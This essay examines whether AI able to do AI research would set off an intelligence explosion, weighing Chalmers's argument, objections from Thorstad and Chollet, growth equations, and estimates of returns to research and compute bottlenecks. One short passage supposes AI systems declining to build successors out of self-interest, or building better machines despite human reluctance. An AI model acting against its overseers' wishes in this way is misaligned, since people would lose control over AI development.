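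AI is a candidate for the next speed-up because it could restore the feedback loop that broke in the twentieth century. Richer societies don't have more children, but they can build more computers. If computers could do research, extra output would again produce extra researchers, and growth might start to accelerate as it did when extra food produced extra people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, makes a similar case without extrapolating from historical growth. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort, on the trends of the time, would grow about 25-fold a year. Once the two were equal, total effort would rise very quickly, even if Hanson's modes were a coincidence. This argument depends on AI that can replace human researchers, and better estimates of the population in 5000 BCE would not help us judge whether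 anyone can build it.

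## Does self-improvement follow from human-level AI?

Good's argument is the usual reason to expect that AI able to replace human researchers would then produce something better than itself. But the argument starts from a more capable machine, an ultraintelligent one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good's argument depends on starting with a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine can design a better machine than people can. If people designed it, it is one of the machines that people can design, so it can also design one better than itself. A machine that only matches people at this task can design whatever they can, including another machine like itself, but Good's reasoning doesn't show that it can design a better one.

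Some later versions require less of the AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, begin their feedback loop once an AI has a "better-than-human capacity for AI design". That AI could be poor at everything else, but it must still be better than people at designing AI. The step from human-level to better-than-human ability therefore needs a separate argument.

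### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to provide that argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
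2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban, that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

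Besides his argument from evolution, Chalmers gives an argument from the brain for expecting AI at all. If the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the brain does. Some philosophers object that a simulated mind might understand nothing. Chalmers replies that his argument concerns only behaviour, since machines whose work looked superintelligent would change the world whether or not they understood anything.

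To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the question is whether AI will come from one. Some methods of producing human-level intelligence aren't extendible. People already do it by having children, but if they have better sex, Chalmers notes, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Simulating a brain more accurately also just gives a better simulation of the same brain. He thinks machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer.

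The step from AI to AI+ doesn't require any machine to improve itself. People could do all the work, provided the method they used to build human-level AI can still produce better systems. Machines have to take over the designing at the next step, from AI+ to AI++.

### Why haven't people improved themselves?

People have had human-level intelligence for a very long time without redesigning their own brains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists this among the arguments that annoyed him in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet.

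The usual reply is that software is much easier to work on than a brain. A scientist who wanted to test a change to the human brain might have to alter an embryo and wait twenty years for the result, and she would be unlikely to get permission. A developer can copy a program, change the copy, run both versions on the same problems and keep the better one, all in an afternoon. She can also move the program to faster computers, while nobody can make neurons fire a thousand times faster.

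An AI that can edit itself may not know what to edit. A neural network could read all the billions of numbers inside it without learning which to change. Developers instead change the training procedure and check whether the new network is better, and a human-level AI could do the same. That might take weeks and a great deal of computing power, so the AI would often be waiting for its next version. Our failure to redesign our brains is poor evidence about whether software could improve itself, but software may still be hard to improve even though it is easy to copy.

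### Can a system outgrow its teachers?

Chalmers considers the possibility that people can create intelligence only up to their own level, and finds it implausible because it would be odd for our ability to run out exactly there. But a limit near our level would be less surprising if the system learned from us. Today's language models start by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. If a model learns to write what a good scientist would write, its ability might level off near that scientist's level.

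One reply is that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily use a computer to multiply two very large primes, then write down the product followed by the primes. A system that has seen only the product must factor it to predict what comes next, and nobody knows a quick way to do that on an ordinary computer. So a system could keep getting better at predicting human text after it passes human ability, although training may not get it anywhere near perfect prediction.

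Developers can also train a system by rewarding success instead of giving it examples to imitate. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and within three days was far better than any person. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this case in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people at reasoning and science in the same way.

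One reason might be that a computer can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, quickly and with little computation. Mathematics is closer to science than Go is, but it shares some of this advantage because computers can check many results automatically. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. AlphaEvolve has language models propose programs and keeps those that score best. That July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, trained partly by reward, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

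These results make it hard to believe that a system that starts from human text must stop at the level of the people who wrote it. They also suggest that systems will pass people first wherever they can easily check their own work. Some AI research is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. AI might therefore be well ahead of the best researchers at some parts of the job while still behind them at others.

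### Do smarter machines design proportionately smarter machines?

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in machines' intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in their ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose that people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than any that people could design, and that machine can design one at least 10 per cent better again. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the machines reach it within 49 generations, because $1.1^{49}$ is about 107.

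Now suppose instead that each gain is half the last, so that 10 per cent leads to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations there are, the total never exceeds

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21.$$

The machines would keep getting better forever without becoming more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than people.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious reason why intelligence might fail to amplify itself. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

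The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so returns could have been high then and fallen later. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing such machines. The example may therefore show the value of design talent rather than of intelligence, which is what the thesis is about.

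Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold until AI++, and only for some type of system that we can build. But with gains of 10 per cent per generation, that still takes 49 generations, and one example from the first generation is little evidence about the forty-ninth.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the returns to research to fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that smarter researchers would not escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. One slow task can also hold up everything else, as human review does once machines write all the code.

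Thorstad compares finding new ideas to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish get harder to catch. This analogy doesn't by itself show that progress would slow, because the amount of research can also grow. If each AI system does much more research than the last, total research might grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns to research measure which grows faster.

Thorstad is also arguing against a stronger claim than Chalmers makes. He doubts that machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He remarks that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for many believers in an explosion. But twenty years fits easily within Chalmers's "decades". Thorstad also doubts that steady doubling would last, so the two do disagree, but someone could accept his case against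 the fastest scenarios and still expect AI++ this century.

### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Nobody can say that a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent without a scale for measuring intelligence. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them by comparison with people and mice, but for most of the argument it assumes that such comparisons make sense.

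In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) shows that whether intelligence can grow without limit can depend on the scale used to measure it. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had devised a formula that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1. Because the scores have a maximum, intelligence on this scale can't grow without limit.

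Hutter then imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play. If someone measured it by 1/(1 − score) instead, it would go from 10 at a score of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99, and would reach infinity at perfect play. Its games would be the same on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible, and he doubts that people are already close to the top of it, though he can't rule it out.

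The evidence also depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the usual rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. A linear rise in a program's rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's.

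El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so we should expect gains to shrink near the top of any such test. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of mistakes, just as a rise from 60 to 80 does.

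Chalmers has a version of his argument that leaves intelligence out. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and the ones we care about, such as science. People can test programming and science separately, so this largely meets the objection. But the link needs evidence, because machines might get steadily better at writing programs and hardly any better at negotiating peace treaties. Chalmers expects the links to be strong enough to make an explosion interesting, but he considers their strength an open question.

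### Is a better brain enough?

Chollet's main objection is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain needs a body, an upbringing and problems to solve, and people do much of their thinking with books, mathematics and computers. He compares trying to raise intelligence by improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt when the workers can't keep up. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but he doesn't think such an AI could design a better one, any more than one person can.

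Some of his supporting arguments are weak. He cites a theorem that no way of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, and concludes that there is no general intelligence. But the theorem counts worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed on heads a thousand times is as likely as not to land on tails next. In our world, learning works. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule that puts the chance of heads, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, at

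$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

A method that learns the bias of any coin is more general than a rule that always gives a probability of 73 per cent. People are more general still, because they can notice that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails. None of these methods works in every imaginable world, but some work in many more situations than others.

Chollet also argues that if intelligence were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would achieve extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all nearly alike, so differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do, just as the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee tell us little about whether people can build rockets.

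His argument about civilisation is much stronger. No single person could build a modern AI system from nothing, and neither could an AI as good as one researcher. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. That refutes the general claim that a single system can never outdo civilisation. But AI research, unlike Go, requires many experiments, on chips that thousands of people help to make.

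But an AI, like a new employee, would inherit the existing books, code and computers and would only have to improve on them. Chollet's argument is therefore a better reason to expect progress to depend on chip factories and power stations than to expect that an AI couldn't design a better AI.

Chollet thinks science, perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving system, has advanced at a steady pace even as its tools have improved. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified AI. But if the cause is that discoveries are getting harder, AI scientists would face the same problem.

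### What could stop machines that are able to improve?

Even if each machine could design a better one, it might not do so. Chalmers notes that circumstances such as war or an energy shortage could prevent it, as could a lack of motive. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they concluded that successors would be bad for them. He considers a lack of motive or deliberate prevention the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, but thinks it far from obvious that either would occur.

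Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent AI+. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This is a reason to doubt that one country would stop alone, but several could still agree to stop together. A machine strongly disposed to build better machines could also do so despite everyone else's reluctance, though he notes that other AI+ systems, if they already existed, might keep it under control.

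Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent AI++ as a defeater, because his claim that there will be AI++ absent defeaters would then be trivially true. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the machines lacked the ability to design much better ones. Shortages are harder to classify. A brilliant AI without enough chips for its experiments could count as unable to design better machines, or as able but prevented by circumstances, and Chalmers admits that the line is blurry.

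### A thousand copies of an average AI researcher

Suppose a company trains an AI system that does AI research exactly as well as an average human AI researcher, then runs a thousand copies of it.

| Part of the argument | Do the thousand copies satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| AI: at least as intelligent as an average person | Yes |
| Extendible method | Probably, if better training would still help |
| AI+: more intelligent than the most intelligent person | No single copy is; the group might be |
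| Proportionality thesis | Open, because no copy is a better designer than the others |
| No defeaters | Open, because it depends on what people and the copies choose to do |

Running the copies faster wouldn't turn them into AI+, because Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Whether the group is more intelligent than its members is harder to say. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky uses the game to show that the intelligence of many minds doesn't simply add up. He was arguing in favour of a single powerful AI, but the game also suggests that a thousand average AIs may not amount to a much more intelligent one. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, although nobody knows whether the effect continues as a group grows without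 limit.

The copies would have advantages over people in an online forum, since they could share everything they knew and work all night. A thousand copies working 168 hours a week would put in as many hours as 4,200 people working 40. But progress wouldn't increase as much as the hours. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still used ordinary computers, progress might speed up only about fiftyfold. The copies would probably do worse, because they would also have to coordinate.

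The biggest difference from hiring a thousand people is that the company could test changes to the researchers themselves. Suppose the copies succeed at half their tasks and an edited version would succeed at 55 per cent. The company would need to try each version on about 1,600 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If each task takes a day, the thousand copies could finish all 3,200 in just over three days, while one researcher would need almost nine years. If each task is a year-long research project, even the thousand copies would need more than three years.

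The company could therefore improve the copies quickly at short tasks, provided it had enough computers to run the tests. Being better at short tasks might not make the copies much better at choosing what to work on, and the next improvement might be harder for the edited version to find than the last. The company couldn't resolve either question from the number of copies. It would have to build successive versions and see whether the gains shrank.

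### Possible, likely or bound to happen?

The argument doesn't support as much confidence as I. J. Good had when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI leads to AI+, an 80 per cent chance that AI+ could then produce AI++, and an 80 per cent chance that nothing would then stop it. Her chance of AI++, given human-level AI, is only 51 per cent. Chalmers claims a "prima facie case", one that stands unless someone finds a good enough reason against it.

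The argument does show that machines could plausibly improve themselves beyond the human level. Thorstad doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and Chollet's argument that one is impossible also seems to rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees.

If developers had AI that did research as well as skilled people, it would probably help them build AI that is better than people at some of that research. They would probably still have room to improve their methods, and they would have many more researchers to do it with. But this makes only the start of the process likely. Someone who accepts every step up to AI+ can still reasonably expect each gain to be smaller than the last, in which case machines would keep designing better machines without an explosion.

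## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

The gains shrink if new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI systems doing research grows. That number can grow without new computers, because each software improvement lets a company run more copies on the same chips.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. The number of copies keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

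Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. One copy writes the first two papers in two months, two copies write the next three in a month and a half, and four copies write the next four and a half in just over a month. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, because the number of copies doubles while the harder problems raise the work by only half. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

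### The growth equation

Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a company gets from each chip, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the scale. $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the percentage growth rate for a team of fixed size falls by about 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

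With a fixed number of human researchers and any $\beta$ above zero, progress slows down. AI changes this because better software also supplies more labour. If a company has $C$ units of computing power and AI does all the research, then $L = CA$, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

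If the company gets no more chips, $C$ stays constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ then shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As the software improves, this rate rises only if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, and falls if $\lambda/\beta$ is below 1.

The returns to research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate them before AI takes over the research, because when both quantities grow steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative effort. If cumulative effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, the returns are 2.

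The notation can cause mistakes because Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, while Forethought uses $r$ for the returns to research. Both pass 1 at the same point, but with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, Ord's $r$ is 1.1 and Forethought's is 1.2.

### Just above the threshold and just below it

Two companies on opposite sides of the threshold between accelerating and fading growth could look much alike for a long time. For example, $\lambda$ could be 0.6 for both, while ideas get harder to find somewhat faster for one than for the other.

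| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% shorter | About 11% longer |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 7.5 first-doubling times | 16.7 first-doubling times |
| Time until the equation reaches infinity | About 15 first-doubling times | Never |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{0.1}$. Each time $A$ doubles, growth becomes $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.933 times as long. The total time is

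$$1 + 0.933 + 0.933^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.933} \approx 15.$$

If the first doubling took six months, roughly how long Forethought thinks AI software recently took to double in efficiency, the equation would reach infinity after about seven and a half years. If it took a month, the equation would reach infinity after 15 months. So crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast explosion.

The returns alone don't determine the pace either. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 and $\beta$ 0.25, the returns would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and growth would take 29 times as long as the first doubling to reach infinity. Growth speeds up whenever $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, at a rate that depends on $\lambda - \beta$.

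Self-improvement can be fast even if it eventually fades. Eth and Davidson consider a case where returns are 0.7, leaving out the effect of researchers duplicating each other's work, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They think this is very roughly as fast as the most powerful systems were improving at the time, when more and better chips were also contributing. With returns of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19 days, then 12, then under eight, and the whole series would fit into three months.

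Progress could therefore be very fast in a loop that is fading and slow in one that is about to take off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the same point about its own threshold, which a laboratory could cross before anyone sees an acceleration. If doublings take about six months and each is 7 per cent shorter than the last, consecutive doublings differ by less than two weeks, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

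### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The growth equation assumes that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. This delay is the generation time, and Ord argues that it largely determines whether growth can reach infinity.

He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the room, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We hear those steps as a continuous howl, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. The steps in AI development may last months or years, in which case a smooth equation can be badly wrong.

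Suppose that capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. But if each year's gain arrives all at once at the end of the year, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, then 42, then 1,806, and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite in every year.

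Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions for reaching infinity at a finite date. Let $T_n$ be the time that the $n$th turn takes, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the capability it adds. Growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_{n} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

Capability passes every level before some fixed date if and only if infinitely many turns of self-improvement finish before that date and their gains add up to more than any fixed number. If only finitely many turns finish, each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite. If infinitely many finish but their gains add up to 50, capability never rises more than 50 above where it started.

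Huge gains can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. If the turns take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity even if every turn multiplies it enormously. If the $n$th turn takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the turns shorten only slightly faster, but together they last about 100 years. Capability then reaches infinity within that time even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, since those gains still add up without limit.

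The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. For decades, computing speed had doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. He imagined AI researchers doing the work that keeps the trend going. After two years, computers are twice as fast, so the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

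$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Every turn brings the same proportional gain, a single doubling. The acceleration comes entirely from the shorter turns.

Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and their speed then multiplies by 16 every year. This growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential, so there is no date at which speed becomes infinite.

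Ord thinks a minimum of this sort is very likely. Some loops are already extremely short, and an AI agent may take seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools around itself. But he expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. Training can also become faster. Forethought's paper suggests that a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency might train the next model in a third of the time and still make it effectively ten times as large. But training time can't fall to zero, and any minimum above zero rules out singular growth.

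He therefore expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress begins at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, each turn takes less time, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later it levels off as the systems approach some limit.

Some smooth equations also describe growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, $A$. Then $dA/dt = A\log A$, and $A$ after $t$ years is $A_0^{e^t}$. If $A$ starts at 10, it is about 520 after one year and about 24 million after two. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth is a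 narrow special case in smooth models, but it is the default in Ord's models.

This makes forecasting harder. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many people would take that as the start of a singularity. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold. But however long the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is singular, because the answer depends on how the process behaves as capability keeps rising. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which might be more informative than growth rates alone.

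As with Hutter's chess program, some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent.

Ord doesn't conclude that self-improvement is safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without otherwise changing the course of that research, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

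### What are the returns to research?

The best-known estimates of returns come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. They compared how fast software efficiency and research effort grew. Forethought reports their central estimates for five areas.

| Area | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits | 1.1 |
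| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, which suggests that software could improve fast enough to sustain a loop. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems. The image recognition estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the loop could fade. Epoch's preliminary work on language models gave a value at least as high.

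The estimate for image recognition uses the number of people in the field as a stand-in for research effort. If those people became more skilled or had much better tools, effort grew faster than headcount, and the true returns were lower than estimated. The estimates also measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, while the basic loop depends on how much it takes to run one.

Eth and Davidson then raise the numbers by up to a factor of two because several kinds of improvement multiply together, such as better training and better tools around the model. They raise them again, plausibly by another factor of two, because better software also makes AI more capable, which efficiency figures largely miss. That gives returns of about 1 to 4. They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made the past improvements while their computing power was growing rapidly, and in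 a software-only explosion it would stay fixed.

The final range therefore depends as much on judgment as on data. The adjustments are reasonable, but each is about as large as the gap between a loop that explodes and one that fades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* cites a separate estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) and gives about even odds that a software loop alone would accelerate.

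The returns must eventually fall towards zero, because a given set of chips can do only so much, and close to that limit even an enormous research effort would achieve almost nothing. Eth and Davidson see no good reason why the limit should be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. They also point out that if such AI arrives soon, the returns will have had less time to fall, so a loop that would accelerate this decade might not accelerate if it started much later.

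### Researchers without enough computers

A thousand extra researchers are of little use if they all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computers matter equally at the start, and a company then gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 270-fold. If it is 0.5, output only about doubles, and if it is zero, output doesn't rise at all.

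Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models. In one, computers and researchers can easily replace each other, so a software-only explosion could happen. In the other, which accounts for how large the leading AI models have become, the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers are nearly useless without extra computers.

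The models differ in how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, better software reduces the computing power each test needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more and more of them. If they have to test ideas at nearly the size of the leading AI systems, and those systems keep growing, the computing power each test needs grows as fast as the chips improve. The public data can't show which is closer to the truth, because they cover only four companies, which publish little about how they use their computers.

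Eth and Davidson suggest that small tests might be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. With plenty of AI researchers, a company could check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study the results more closely. The researchers could also turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model.

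They also give a reason for pessimism. Each time computing power grew, researchers could look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. If the chips stay fixed, that supply of easy improvements ends.

People can be a bottleneck as well as computers, for example when humans have to review code. If people have to do a tenth of the work in a research project, making the AI cheaper to run can never speed the project up more than tenfold, but an AI that could do half of their share would raise the limit to twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the difference between cheaper and more capable AI into the growth model. One number sets how much the cost of AI labour falls as technology improves, and another sets how much the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The model leaves out the shortage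 of computers for experiments and training, so it covers only the question of when AI can replace human researchers.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Most of these estimates are about a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also covers the present, when people still do much of it. The paper looks for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing.

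Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \begin{matrix}\text{extra research effort}\\ \text{from more capable AI}\end{matrix} \times \begin{matrix}\text{extra capability from}\\ \text{more efficient software}\end{matrix} > 1.$$

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one. They estimate from past data that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set the returns to research at 1 because both efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

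If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, a doubling of efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, roughly doubles it. With returns of 1, that is just enough to keep progress going at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure is around 9 per cent, based on the gains AI engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. A doubling of efficiency then raises research productivity by only about half. The three numbers multiply to about 0.6, so on these figures the loop adds to progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

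This result depends heavily on the estimated returns. The table keeps their other numbers and changes how fast efficiency and research effort grow.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Returns to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

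The higher growth rates for efficiency are plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves list one of tenfold for all improvements together. At sixfold, the loop would need a gain of about 9 per cent, which is what Cunningham and colleagues think it has. At tenfold, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has risen sharply as a result, the returns are lower and the loop is further from sustaining itself.

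In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They see no overwhelming evidence that any single bottleneck would stop an acceleration, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point seems to be rising. The 9 per cent figure is therefore reasonable evidence about the recent past but a poor guide to the next few years.

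The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it. Suppose training a model consists of two equally expensive steps, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, because AI will almost certainly help more with some parts of training than with others.

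They also describe a narrower acceleration, in which AI improves very quickly at designing algorithms, where results are easy to check, without a matching effect on the wider economy. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at tasks whose results can't be scored automatically.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

If software improvements aren't enough to sustain an explosion, AI could still help make more and better chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* bases its three explosions on loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It argues that AI will probably take over software first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies can easily collect data on it. Factories will probably come last, because robots would have to do physical work in many industries, including mining.

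| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
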